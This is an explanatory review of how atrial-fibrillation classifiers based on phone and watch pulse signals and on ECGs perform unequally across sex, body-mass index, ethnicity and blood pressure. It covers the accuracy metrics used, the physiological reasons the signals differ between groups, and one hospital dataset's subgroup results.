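# Unequal accuracy of heart-rhythm AI across sex, body-mass index, ethnicity and blood pressure

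## How heart-rhythm classifiers work and how their accuracy is measured by group

A rhythm classifier is a program that assigns a recording of the heartbeat to a type of heart rhythm. Many of the classifiers in phones and watches are designed to detect atrial fibrillation (AF), a common irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. They use one of two signals. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A hospital ECG has up to 12 leads, or viewing angles, while a watch ECG usually has one. Photoplethysmography (PPG) uses light to measure the blood-volume pulse in the skin. It needs only a light and a light sensor, which phones, many watches and hospital finger clips contain.

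These programs can be more accurate for some groups of people than for others. *Fibricheck detection capabilities for atrial fibrillation (FDA–AF)* (Sollee, Cheema and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of FibriCheck, a phone app that looks for AF in PPG recordings. The app's sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, was 96.3% overall and 79.6% in participants with dark skin. It therefore missed about one AF recording in 27 overall and one in five among participants with dark skin. Such a difference may not show in the overall figure, because larger groups dominate the average. Researchers therefore use stratified evaluation, in which they split a test set into subgroups by recorded traits such as sex, body-mass index (BMI) class, ethnicity or blood-pressure class, and report accuracy separately for each.

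### Sinus rhythm, fibrillation and flutter in the two signals

A normal heartbeat starts in the sinus node, a patch of tissue in the upper right chamber that sets the heart's pace, so the normal rhythm is called sinus rhythm. On an ECG, each such beat has the same parts in the same order, as the example traces in *A Review of Atrial Fibrillation Detection Methods as a Service* show. A small P wave appears as the upper chambers (the atria) activate, followed by a sharp QRS complex as the lower chambers (the ventricles) activate and a T wave as the ventricles recover. The tip of the QRS complex is the R peak, and the time between consecutive R peaks is the RR interval. In sinus rhythm, these intervals are nearly equal.

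In atrial fibrillation (AF), the atria lose their coordination. *2024 ESC Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation* (Van Gelder, Rienstra and colleagues, 2024) describes an ECG with no discernible, regular P waves and with RR intervals that follow no pattern. In atrial flutter, a related rhythm, the atria beat very fast but in an organized way. In *Prevalence of atrial fibrillation*, a Swiss population study, physicians identified typical flutter on the ECG by a saw-tooth line of atrial waves, with one ventricular beat for every two to four atrial beats.

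PPG carries less information than an ECG. *Real-world validation of smartphone-based photoplethysmography for rate and rhythm monitoring* explains that the device shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes with each pulse of blood. The trace is a row of humps, one for each pulse. It shows no P waves or saw teeth, only the timing, height and shape of the pulses. AF still shows up well. In *Two causes of palpitations, detected by photoplethysmography on a mobile phone*, Gielen and Gielen (2018) published a recording in which the fast, uneven pulses of AF, which vary in height, give way to the slower, regular pulses of sinus rhythm. Readers often look at two plots alongside the trace. A tachogram shows the intervals between beats in order, and in AF its points scatter. A Poincaré plot shows each interval against the next, and in AF it lacks the tight cluster typical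 of sinus rhythm.

Flutter is much harder to identify. If the ventricles beat once for every two atrial waves, 300 atrial waves a minute produce an even pulse of 150, which looks like a fast sinus rhythm. In *Validation of a novel smartphone-based photoplethysmographic method for ambulatory heart rhythm diagnostics* (Fernstad, Svennberg and colleagues, 2024), 280 patients made simultaneous phone PPG and single-lead ECG recordings, and experienced readers judged each kind separately. Disagreements over whether a PPG trace showed sinus rhythm or flutter amounted to 62.9% of the traces finally read as flutter, compared with 4.5% for AF. Flutter was also harder to read on the single-lead ECG, where the figures were 29.6% and 2.4%.

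Van Gelder and colleagues accept an ECG with one or more leads as proof of AF, but not PPG. In a survey cited in *Accuracy of Physicians Interpreting Photoplethysmography and Electrocardiography Tracings to Detect Atrial Fibrillation*, 83% of cardiologists would diagnose AF from a single-lead ECG and 27% from a PPG output. Yet in the paper's own test, physicians detected AF no better with the ECG than with the PPG trace and its two plots. This result might not hold in a clinic, where other irregular rhythms are more common.

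### From a signal to a score, and from a score to a flag

FibriCheck runs three convolutional neural networks in sequence. Each network passes small filters, learned from examples, along a signal and combines their outputs into a decision. The user holds a finger over the phone's camera for 60 seconds, and the app converts the video into traces of red, green and blue light and removes noise from them. The first network marks stretches that are too noisy to use. If these total more than 30 seconds, the app reports insufficient quality and stops. The second network locates the heartbeats and produces the tachogram. The third, which the company trained on more than a million recordings with rhythm labels, classifies the signal as "regular", "possible AF" or "unclassified". The app reports AF only as "possible" because US regulators reserve a definite diagnosis for an ECG.

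A flag of this kind usually comes from a numerical score. *Deriving Health Metrics from the Photoplethysmogram* (Moulaeifard, Aston and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained on data from intensive-care patients. It analyses short stretches of signal called segments, each 30 seconds long in this case, and one patient may supply thousands. At 125 measurements a second, each segment contains 3,750 values. A filter removes slow drift and fast noise, and the network converts what remains into a score between 0 and 1 for each rhythm. During training, an optimisation procedure compares these scores with the correct labels and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights to reduce the error, until AF segments tend to score high for AF and other segments low.

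The classifier flags a recording when its score passes a decision threshold, which people choose. A lower threshold catches more atrial fibrillation but also raises more false alarms.

ECG classifiers follow the same process, and developers also train them to detect conditions other than rhythm disorders. One is low ejection fraction (weak pumping by the left ventricle), which doctors normally confirm with an ultrasound scan. *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* (Bartusik-Aebisher, Rogóż and Aebisher, 2025) cites a trial of 22,641 primary-care patients in which access to such a model raised early diagnoses of the condition from 1.6% to 2.1%.

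### What the accuracy figures measure

Specificity is the share of non-cases that a test correctly classifies as negative. Like sensitivity, it depends on which recordings are counted. Fernstad and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 99.0% for manual PPG reading without the flutter recordings and 97.7% with them. Sollee and colleagues excluded 99 flutter recordings and 48 recordings of insufficient quality from their main analysis. Excluding poor-quality recordings matters for comparisons between groups because if an app rejects one group's signals more often, more people in that group get no result, and neither sensitivity nor specificity reflects this.

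Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct. A person who gets an alert would want this figure, which depends heavily on how common the condition is. In the FibriCheck trial, about a quarter of the recordings came from people in AF, and 98.0% of flags were correct. Sollee and colleagues recalculated this figure for a population in which 6% have AF and got 90.1%. Of 1,000 people in that population, 60 have AF and the app flags about 58 of them, but it also flags about 7 of the 940 without it. AF is more common in some groups than in others, so two groups with identical sensitivity and specificity can have different predictive values.

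The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that the model scores a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It doesn't require a threshold. Calibration is how closely the model's predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model gives a thousand segments a probability of 0.8, about 800 of them should be atrial fibrillation. The performance gap is the difference between the best and worst subgroups on one of these measures, and it can be large on one measure and small on another.

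In an invented example, a classifier scores 1,000 people from 0 to 100. They are split into two groups of 500, A and B, with 50 cases of AF in each. Everyone in group B scores 20 points lower than their counterpart in group A, perhaps because the sensor picks up a weaker signal from group B.

| True rhythm | People in each group | Score in group A | Score in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AF | 30 | 90 | 70 |
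| AF | 15 | 70 | 50 |
| AF | 5 | 40 | 20 |
| No AF | 18 | 80 | 60 |
| No AF | 27 | 50 | 30 |
| No AF | 405 | 20 | 0 |

Each group has 50 × 450 = 22,500 possible pairs of one person with AF and one without. The person with AF has the higher score in 22,005 of these pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.978. The AUROC is the same for both groups because subtracting 20 points from everyone's score doesn't change their order.

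With a single threshold of 65 for everyone, the software flags 45 of the 50 people with AF in group A, a sensitivity of 90%, and 18 of the 450 without it, a specificity of 96%. In group B it flags 30 of the 50 people with AF, a sensitivity of 60%, and raises no false alarms. The performance gap is zero on AUROC but 30 percentage points on sensitivity. Pooled sensitivity is 75%, which is too low for group A and too high for group B. Calibration also fails, since none of the 27 people in group A with a score of 50 has AF, while all 15 people in group B with that score do.

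A threshold of 45 for group B would make its results match group A's exactly, so the gap comes from the cut-off and not from any loss of information in the signal. Moulaeifard and colleagues report AUROC, and also sensitivity with the threshold set so that specificity is at least 0.80. If analysts refit that threshold within each subgroup, the results will not show a gap like the one above, even though users of a device with a single threshold would still experience it. Sollee and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity by skin tone but no AUROC, so readers cannot tell whether a different threshold would have found the missed cases.

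### How people end up in a group

Sex usually comes from the health record, and Moulaeifard and colleagues took it from there as male or female. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. That study used the World Health Organization's classes: underweight below 18.5, normal from 18.5 to 24.9, overweight from 25 to 29.9, and obese from 30. Sollee and colleagues split BMI only at 30, so their lower group combines underweight, normal and overweight people.

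Moulaeifard and colleagues followed clinical guidelines for blood pressure. Systolic pressure is the pressure as the heart contracts, and diastolic pressure is the pressure between beats, both in millimetres of mercury. When the two fall in different stages of hypertension, the higher stage applies.

| Class | Systolic | | Diastolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotension | below 90 | or | below 60 |
| Normal | 90–119 | and | 60–79 |
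| Elevated | 120–129 | and | below 80 |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 130–139 | or | 80–89 |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 140 or more | or | 90 or more |

These classes describe a blood-pressure reading, and a patient's pressure can move through several of them in a day. Sollee and colleagues instead recorded whether a participant had a history of hypertension. Someone whose blood-pressure tablets work well has that history but a normal reading, so the two studies' results for "hypertension" concern partly different people.

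Ethnicity is the least certain of the traits. The patient may have chosen the label, or staff may have entered it at admission, perhaps from appearance or a surname, and datasets often don't record which. Moulaeifard and colleagues merged the hospital's original labels into White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Other, following a 1997 US government standard. "Other" covers 11.9% of the patients in their rhythm dataset.

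Ethnicity labels are a poor stand-in for skin tone. The pigment melanin affects a PPG sensor's signal, and a category such as Hispanic or Asian includes people with very pale and very dark skin. A classifier could fail on the darkest skin in every category and still have similar average accuracy across categories. Ethnic groups may also differ in age, illness or treatment, so a gap in accuracy between them does not prove an optical cause.

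Researchers who want to classify participants by skin tone often use the Fitzpatrick scale, which sorts skin into six types by its response to ultraviolet light, from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Sollee and colleagues called types I and II pale, III and IV medium, and V and VI dark. The scale is more relevant than ethnicity to how skin affects an optical sensor's readings, but it is coarse and does not measure the light the sensor receives.

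### What a wrong result costs a patient

*Visual Reassessment with Flux-Interval Plot Configuration after Automatic Classification* (Chu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) notes that AF often causes no symptoms and that anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting, can reduce the stroke risk it brings. Van Gelder and colleagues put the relative risk of ischaemic stroke, the type caused by a blocked artery, at 2.3 compared with people without AF, while Sollee and colleagues cite a fivefold risk of stroke. Most observational studies of harm from AF mix patients who take anticoagulants with patients who do not, which may explain part of the difference.

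Missing a case of atrial fibrillation (AF) can leave a treatable risk of stroke untreated. Sollee and colleagues report that up to 20% of patients who arrive with an AF-related stroke had no earlier AF diagnosis, and that over 90% of those patients met the criteria for long-term anticoagulants. Van Gelder and colleagues found no relation between symptoms and later stroke, so feeling well does not protect a patient.

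A false alarm does less harm per person than a missed case but can affect many more people, because most users of a watch or phone do not have AF. Bartusik-Aebisher and colleagues single out false alarms as the main problem of one smartwatch that otherwise detected AF well. A false alarm first leads to worry, an appointment and an ECG. A doctor may then order days of monitoring even if the ECG is normal, because a standard 12-lead ECG covers only ten seconds and can miss AF that comes and goes. A mistaken diagnosis would lead to blood tests, perhaps an ultrasound scan of the heart, and drugs that increase bleeding. The European guideline requires an ECG before treatment to prevent such misdiagnoses. No equivalent check exists for missed cases, because the device's flag is what prompts the ECG.

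## Why heart signals differ with sex, body size, skin and blood pressure

A rhythm classifier can be less accurate for a group of people because their bodies produce a different signal, or because its training data contained too few people like them. Researchers can study the signal on its own with simulations, artificial fingers and recordings from volunteers. Skin, fat and arteries alter the optical pulse, and software can tell most women's ECGs from men's. But these differences mostly affect the size and shape of each beat, whereas AF shows mainly in the timing between beats.

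### Melanin and the colour of the light

Most of the light that returns to a PPG sensor is steady, because skin, fat and bone barely change from moment to moment. Engineers call this steady part DC and the small part that varies with each pulse AC, by analogy with direct and alternating current. The AC/DC ratio is the strength of the pulse relative to the steady light.

Melanin sits in the epidermis, the outermost layer of the skin, which has no blood vessels. Light has to cross that layer on the way in and again on the way out. The amount that survives falls exponentially with the length of the path:

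I = I₀ × e^(−μL)

Here I₀ is the light that enters, I is the light that remains, L is the path length and μ is the absorption coefficient, which rises with the amount of melanin. Melanin absorbs green light more strongly than red, and red more strongly than infrared. Many watches use green light anyway because it can give more accurate heart rates than red during movement, as *The Importance of Data Quality Control in Using Fitbit Device Data* explains.

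Osorio-Sanchez, May and Kyriacou (2026), in *Quantitative evaluation of skin pigmentation effects on photoplethysmography using vascular finger phantoms*, measured the effect on a silicone finger. A pump sent dark fluid through channels inside the finger 60 times a minute, and the researchers covered the finger with pale, then medium, then dark artificial skin. Only the skin changed, which is impossible to arrange with real people. The table gives median results for pale and then dark skin, with the light and the sensor on the same side of the finger.

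| Light | Pulse height (volts) | AC/DC ratio (%) | Signal-to-noise ratio (decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 2.01 → 0.33 | 6.2 → 3.5 | 28.7 → 15.4 |
| Red | 6.89 → 3.09 | 5.3 → 3.7 | 37.4 → 35.2 |
| Infrared | 8.57 → 5.59 | 5.9 → 4.3 | 38.1 → 38.3 |

Under dark skin, the green pulse lost 84% of its height and the infrared pulse lost 35%, but the infrared signal was no noisier and the green pulse still had about 35 times the power of the noise. However, the finger stayed still, and the noise measure ignored disturbances at the same frequencies as the pulse, where arm movement causes much of its interference. The brightness of the light was also fixed, whereas Garmin and Apple have built devices that brighten the light when the signal is weak, according to *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* (2025).

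Melanin weakens the signal in simulations, but estimates of how much vary. Most simulations use the Monte Carlo method, which sends millions of virtual light particles through model tissue and scatters each one at random. *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light-tissue interactions* (Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou, 2024) reports an AC/DC ratio for red light more than six times higher in light skin than in dark skin. *Analysis of the Effect of Skin Pigmentation and Oxygen Saturation* (2025), by the same researchers, reports a fall of only 3–4% in red light at the peak of the pulse. The two studies measured different quantities, and neither figure can be converted directly into a number of misread heartbeats.

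### Thicker skin and deeper arteries

Obesity tends to thicken the dermis, the layer beneath the epidermis, and to put more fat above the arteries. Light then travels further to reach the pulsing blood, and the tissue absorbs or scatters more of it. In *Synthetic photoplethysmography (PPG) of the radial artery through parallelized Monte Carlo*, Boonya-ananta, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021) simulated this at the radial artery, where people feel for a pulse at the wrist. They calculated how much the artery widens with each beat, about 0.4 mm on an inner diameter of 2.5 mm, then simulated the returning light at 89 positions of the passing pulse.

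To model a rise in BMI from 25 to 45, the researchers thickened the dermis from 1.0 to 2.5 mm and moved the artery from 2.5 mm to at least 3.5 mm below the surface. The AC/DC ratio fell 43%, from 8.1% to 4.66%, although the artery pulsed as before. When they changed one feature at a time, the thicker dermis cut the ratio by 41% and the deeper artery cut it by 32%. Raising melanin from 3% to 42% of the epidermis cut the ratio by 17%. Body size therefore had a larger effect than skin tone in this model, but the pulse waves were simulated for red light, and melanin would matter more under green light.

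The model also left out the pulsing of small vessels near the surface, which contributes much of the signal in watches that use green light. The team compared the shape of its simulated wave with recordings from a few healthy volunteers, but did not test the effect of BMI in real people.

Ajmal and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo analysis of optical heart rate sensors in commercial wearables*, applied the same method to three watches, varying BMI from 20 to 45 and skin from Fitzpatrick type I to VI. The largest signal loss was 61.2%, in the Fitbit Versa 2, for high BMI and dark skin combined. The maximum was 32% in the Apple Watch Series 5 and 32.9% in the Polar M600, so sensor design made nearly a twofold difference. All three figures are theoretical limits for the light and detector that sit closest together in each watch.

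### Stiff arteries and the shape of the pulse

Blood pressure changes the shape of the pulse wave more than its path through the skin. Each beat sends a pressure wave down the arteries, and the PPG trace rises steeply to a main peak, falls to a small dip called the dicrotic notch and then forms a second, lower peak. Part of the wave bounces back where arteries branch, and this echo shapes the later part of the trace. Stiff arteries carry the wave faster. For an idealised thin-walled tube, the Moens–Korteweg equation gives its speed:

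c = √(Eh / 2ρr)

E is the stiffness of the wall, h its thickness, r the radius of the tube and ρ the density of blood. With the dimensions Boonya-ananta and colleagues used, the speed rises from about 7.3 to 9.1 metres a second as stiffness increases across the range they cite, from 0.70 to 1.10 megapascals. The echo then returns sooner and overlaps the main peak, which blurs the notch. Fine and colleagues (2021) report in *Sources of Inaccuracy in Photoplethysmography for Continuous Cardiovascular Monitoring* that as arteries stiffen with age, the wave travels faster, the upstroke becomes less steep and the notch fades.

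High blood pressure probably has similar effects. It stretches artery walls until they resist further stretching, and over years it thickens them. When pressure is very low, the body may narrow the vessels in the skin to protect the vital organs, which shrinks the pulse in a finger. These are arguments from physiology. Fine and colleagues list changes that occur with age, which also thins the skin, so those changes do not isolate the effect of blood pressure.

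### Sex and body size in the ECG

An ECG uses no light, so skin colour has no optical effect on it, but sex and body size do change the recording. Siegersma, van de Leur and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural networks reveal novel sex-specific electrocardiographic features relevant for mortality risk*, summarise the known sex differences. On average, women have a faster heart rate, a shorter QRS complex, smaller QRS and T waves in the chest leads, and a longer corrected QT interval (the time from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, adjusted for heart rate). Sex hormones may contribute to these differences. Women also tend to have smaller hearts, which generate less voltage, and breast tissue can add distance between the heart and the chest electrodes.

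Doctors already allow for some of these differences. The Cornell criterion, which uses QRS voltage to look for thickened heart muscle, has a limit of 2.8 millivolts for men and 2.0 for women. If it used the male limit for everyone, it would miss more women with the condition.

Body fat weakens the ECG in a similar way to breast tissue, since voltage falls with distance from the heart. Abdominal fat can also push the diaphragm up, making the heart lie more horizontally. Each lead records the heart's electrical activity along one direction, so turning the heart makes the waves taller in some leads and smaller in others. A watch ECG usually measures between the two arms, so a more horizontal heart may give it a taller QRS complex. The P wave is the most likely to be lost in a weak signal because it is already small, and its absence is one of the two signs of AF on an ECG.

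Karabayir, Celik and colleagues (2025), in *Electrocardiographic sex index*, trained a neural network to identify a patient's recorded sex from a 12-lead ECG alone, using an archive of more than 3.5 million ECGs from one American medical centre. On patients not used in training, the AUROC was 0.947 and the model classified 87% of ECGs correctly in each sex. On recordings from two Chinese hospitals, the AUROC was 0.916. The model scored each ECG from 0 (most female) to 1 (most male), and the sexes became harder to separate with age. Between ages 18–29 and ages 60 and over, women's average score rose from 0.20 to 0.30, while men's fell from 0.76 to 0.70. Men's and women's ECGs are therefore most alike in older people, who are also the most likely to have AF.

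This result shows that removing sex from a dataset does not prevent a model from inferring it. A network that learns to detect heart disease could also learn to recognise women, and then assign them a lower risk because fewer women in its training data had the diagnosis. Or it could use sex to assess a woman's QT interval against the female norm, which would make it more accurate. Finding out whether a rhythm classifier does either requires measuring its accuracy in each sex. The same applies to models that identify recorded race from an ECG.

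Siegersma and colleagues give a reason to expect that sex differences in the ECG have little effect on AF detection. Their model identified sex from normal ECGs with an AUROC of 0.96, using a single representative beat made by aligning all the beats in a ten-second recording and taking the median voltage. This beat contains no RR intervals, so the information about sex was in its shape, and a classifier can detect irregular timing without using the shape of the beat.

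### Why a weak pulse can still reveal AF

Halving the height of every pulse does not move its peak, so the intervals between beats stay the same. *Evaluation of the performance of a machine learning based atrial fibrillation screening* tested a blood-pressure cuff that uses no light and looks for AF only in the intervals between pressure pulses. It flagged 77 of 79 recordings with AF and wrongly flagged one of 92 without it. Both missed recordings had a temporarily regular rhythm, and the false alarm came from a patient with frequent premature beats. The heart rhythm was enough to explain all three errors, without a weak signal.

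Errors start when the pulse is too weak for software to distinguish from noise. In a regular rhythm with 0.8 seconds between beats, one missed beat produces a gap of 1.6 seconds, and a few of these gaps can look like AF. Mistaking noise for beats has a similar effect. In a patient with AF, the intervals usually remain irregular even if the software misses a beat. A weak signal should therefore cause false alarms and rejected recordings before it causes missed cases. The FibriCheck result does not fit this pattern, since the app missed more cases in participants with dark skin. This may be because neural networks that take in the whole trace can also respond to the height and shape of the pulses.

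### Pulse oximeters and beat detectors

A pulse oximeter uses the same kind of signal for a harder task. It estimates how much oxygen the blood carries from a comparison of two colours:

R = (AC/DC for red) ÷ (AC/DC for infrared)

Blood rich in oxygen absorbs less red light and more infrared, so a low R means high oxygen. The device converts R into a percentage using a curve that its maker derived from volunteers' data. If melanin weakens the red pulse more than the infrared one, R falls and the oxygen reading comes out too high. In the 2025 simulation by Al-Halawani and colleagues, darker skin reduced the infrared intensity by less than 0.2% and the red by 3–4%. Brighter light would not correct this mismatch.

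The error can hide dangerous illness. Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, compared oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients on extra oxygen. Their University of Michigan group included 1,333 White and 276 Black patients (Physician's Weekly, 2021). When the oximeter showed 92–96%, the true oxygen level was below 88% in 12% of measurements in Black patients and 4% in White patients, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020). In a second group from several hospitals, the shares were 17% and 6%. A later systematic review, *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, also concluded that oximeters probably miss low oxygen more often in Black patients. Regulators have since reconsidered how makers should test these devices.

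Finding beats needs only one colour of light and no conversion curve. Charlton and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting beats in the photoplethysmogram*, tested open-source beat detectors on hospital and wearable recordings, most of which had a simultaneous ECG as the reference. They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of true beats it found with the share of its detections that were real. One of the two best detectors had a median F1 of 98.5% in Black patients and 97.5% in White patients. Of the eight detectors that worked well at rest, five scored lower in White patients, but none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

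Movement and AF had much larger effects. The same eight detectors scored 93–96% when people sat and 60–77% when they walked. They scored 99.4–99.7% without AF and 91.8–97.1% with it, mainly because they missed beats. The comparison of Black and White patients used hospital recordings, so it does not show how a green-light watch performs on a moving arm. The test also counted a detected beat as correct if it fell within 150 milliseconds of the true one. Errors of that size hardly affect an average heart rate, but they could distort the intervals between beats that an AF detector depends on.

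### Heart-rate tests by skin tone

Tests of watches on volunteers come closer to everyday use, though they measure average heart rate, not rhythm. *Investigating sources of inaccuracy in wearable optical heart rate sensors* (Bent et al., 2020) found no steady trend with skin tone. At rest, the average error was largest in the darkest skin type, at 10.6 beats a minute, and smallest in the second darkest, at 8.6. During activity, it was largest in the third darkest (type IV). An earlier study of older watches had found more error in darker skin, so better hardware may have narrowed the gap.

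More recent results are still mixed:

- *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types* compared a watch with an ECG chest strap in 29 people who walked or jogged. Skin tone had no significant overall effect. However, two people had extreme errors, and both were among the seven with the darkest skin.
- Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025), in *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, tested a Fitbit on an exercise bike. Its accuracy worsened as heart rates rose, particularly in people with darker skin, as the Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute (2024) reported.
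- Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, tested four watches on 58 people. The average error was 4.5% in type V skin and 2.7–2.9% in types III and IV, but only four participants had type V skin.

Kostrna and colleagues also provide the best check on the BMI simulations. Participants with a BMI above 30 had the same average size of error as those below 25, even though the simulated loss of signal is large. But their readings leaned further in one direction and agreed less consistently with the chest strap. Women's readings also agreed less consistently than men's, although the average size of error did not differ.

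Skin categories may partly explain the disagreement. In *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025) used a colour-measuring instrument, noting that earlier heart-rate studies had not measured melanin. Missing readings may also hide errors, since Kostrna and colleagues note that a watch can skip a measurement when the signal is poor.

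### Predictions for rhythm classifiers

Based on the optics, gaps between skin tones should be largest in watches that use green light on moving arms, and small in finger clips that use red or infrared light on patients at rest. Gaps between ethnic groups should be smaller than gaps between skin tones, since ethnicity is only a rough guide to skin tone. A high BMI should also weaken PPG signals, causing more rejected recordings and false alarms in the heaviest people but little change in those who are slightly overweight.

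High blood pressure should hardly affect a PPG classifier that uses only the intervals between beats. It could affect one that analyses the whole wave, especially if its training data included few people with stiff arteries. Very low pressure could make both kinds less accurate, because it can make the pulse hard to detect.

Sex should matter little for AF detection with either signal. It should matter more for ECG models that detect conditions such as low ejection fraction, because these models rely on the voltage and shape of each beat. The same should be true of BMI in ECG models. If a classifier shows a large gap between groups whose signals are equally clear, the sensor is a less likely cause than the training data, the decision threshold or differences in the patients' illnesses.

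## One pulse-signal classifier tested across all four kinds of group

Moulaeifard and colleagues split the results of one PPG classifier by sex, BMI, ethnicity and blood pressure, and also by heart rate. They note that researchers seldom do this. AF detection was good in every sex, BMI, ethnicity and blood-pressure group, with AUROCs from 0.92 to 0.99. The gaps between groups were larger for sinus rhythm and flutter, and the BMI result contradicted the prediction from optics. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how the researchers labelled the recordings, how heart rates differed between the groups and where the decision thresholds lay.

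### Six million segments from one hospital

The recordings come from MIMIC-III, an archive of intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG* (Moulaeifard, Charlton and Strodthoff, 2026) publishes the part of the archive that contains PPG signals. This part has 6,399,754 segments of 30 seconds from 6,189 patients, or about 8.6 hours per patient. The patients' average age is 64, and 43.9% are women. 72.0% are White, 9.2% Black, 4.1% Hispanic and 2.8% Asian.

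Hackstein, Alastruey and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmark Problems and Benchmark Datasets* that the signals came mostly from finger clips. They add that hospital patients are sick, undergoing treatment and often on medication. The results therefore apply to these patients, not to watch users.

The rhythm labels come from bedside notes by hospital staff. For each note, the researchers took up to 15 minutes of the signal before it, cut it into as many as 30 segments and gave every segment the same label. If a patient went into AF five minutes before the note, the first 20 of 30 segments have the wrong label.

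*MIMIC-III-Ext-PPG, a PPG-based Benchmark Dataset* (Moulaeifard, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared the dataset's labels for 16,476 segments with cardiologists' readings of the ECG. Of the segments that the cardiologists called AF, 86.6% had an AF label, 7.0% had a flutter label and 6.0% had a sinus-rhythm label. No segment that they called non-AF had an AF label. A classifier that correctly recognises AF in one of the mislabelled segments is marked wrong. If staff recorded AF less reliably in one group of patients, the classifier would seem less accurate in that group.

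The researchers also dropped every segment in which software could not assess the pulse in all three ten-second parts. They kept low-quality signals if the pulses were usable. If dark skin or a high BMI made more of a group's signals unusable, the accuracy figures would not show it.

### Two networks and three tasks

The dataset is divided into ten parts, called folds, and each patient appears in only one. Moulaeifard and colleagues trained their networks on seven folds, used another to choose the best version of each network, and tested on the last two, which hold about 1,240 patients. The folds have a similar balance of rhythms, ages and heart diagnoses, but the researchers did not balance them by sex, BMI, ethnicity or blood pressure. The number of Hispanic patients in the test folds, for example, therefore depended partly on chance.

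They compared a large neural network, XResNet1d101, with a much smaller one, LeNet1D, on three tasks:

- In the first, the network gives each segment one score for AF and another for flutter, and all other rhythms count as negatives.
- In the second, it gives one score for sinus rhythm at any speed and another for AF or flutter.
- In the third, it gives separate scores for 13 rhythms. These include normal-rate sinus rhythm, fast sinus rhythm (sinus tachycardia), slow sinus rhythm (sinus bradycardia) and three kinds of pacemaker rhythm.

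Across the whole test set, the large network had an AUROC of 0.96 for AF, 0.77 for flutter and 0.92 for sinus rhythm. The small network had 0.94, 0.78 and 0.90. Both networks did worst on flutter, which human readers also find difficult to identify in PPG traces.

The large network also reached 0.97 for AF on an outside dataset, which Hackstein and colleagues describe as 91 ten-second recordings from 91 patients. However, Moulaeifard and colleagues left out the recordings with premature beats, which can make a pulse irregular and cause false alarms. They reported results by group only for the large network on the Boston data.

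### AF detection by group

The table gives the large network's AUROC for each group. The AF and flutter figures come from the first task and the sinus-rhythm figures from the second. A dash means there were too few samples.

| Group | AF | Sinus rhythm | Flutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Women | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Men | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Normal BMI | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
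| Overweight | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Obese | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| White | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| Black | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Asian | 0.98 | 0.98 | – |
| Hispanic | 0.95 | 0.82 | – |
| Hypotension | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Normal blood pressure | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Elevated blood pressure | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Stage 1 hypertension | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Stage 2 hypertension | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

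For AF, the performance gap was 0.01 between the sexes, 0.03 between ethnic groups, 0.04 between blood-pressure classes and 0.06 between BMI classes. The BMI gap is larger than it looks, because the classifier ranked a segment without AF above a segment with AF in about 8% of pairs at normal BMI, compared with about 2% in obesity.

White patients supplied most of the training data, yet the classifier was no more accurate for them than for anyone else. The small gaps between ethnic groups are consistent with the optics of finger clips on patients at rest. Moulaeifard and colleagues also cite the earlier test of beat detectors, which found no significant difference between Black and White patients. There were 100 patients in each group, according to *The MSPTDfast photoplethysmography beat detection algorithm*. Those patients also came from MIMIC, so the test is not independent evidence.

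None of the figures has a confidence interval. If the data were split proportionally, the test folds contain about 50 Hispanic and 35 Asian patients. If AF was as common among them as in the whole dataset, about nine of the Hispanic patients and six of the Asian patients had it. A difference of 0.03 between groups this small could easily be due to chance. The table also has no row for "Other", a group that is larger than the Black group and includes everyone whose ethnicity the hospital did not record.

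### Larger gaps in sinus rhythm and flutter

The AUROC for sinus rhythm was 0.84 at normal BMI and 0.96 in obesity. It was 0.82 in Hispanic patients and 0.98 in Asian patients. With specificity at 80% or more, sensitivity was 66% in Hispanic patients and 99% in Asian patients. It is doubtful that the lower figures for Hispanic patients reflect a serious failure, because in the third task the AUROC for the same patients was 0.91 for normal-rate sinus rhythm and 0.98 for sinus tachycardia.

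One possible explanation is the mix of other rhythms in each group. The classifier has to distinguish sinus rhythm from pacemaker rhythms as well as from AF and flutter. A pacemaker can produce an even pulse, and a PPG trace does not show the electrical spikes that identify pacing on an ECG. The AUROC for atrial pacing was only 0.63 in Hispanic patients. For ventricular pacing, it was 0.65 in patients with normal BMI and 0.95 in those with obesity. A few patients with pacemakers, each supplying hundreds of segments, could therefore lower a group's sinus-rhythm figure even if the classifier recognised sinus rhythm equally well in everyone. Moulaeifard and colleagues do not report how common each rhythm was in each group, so readers cannot check this.

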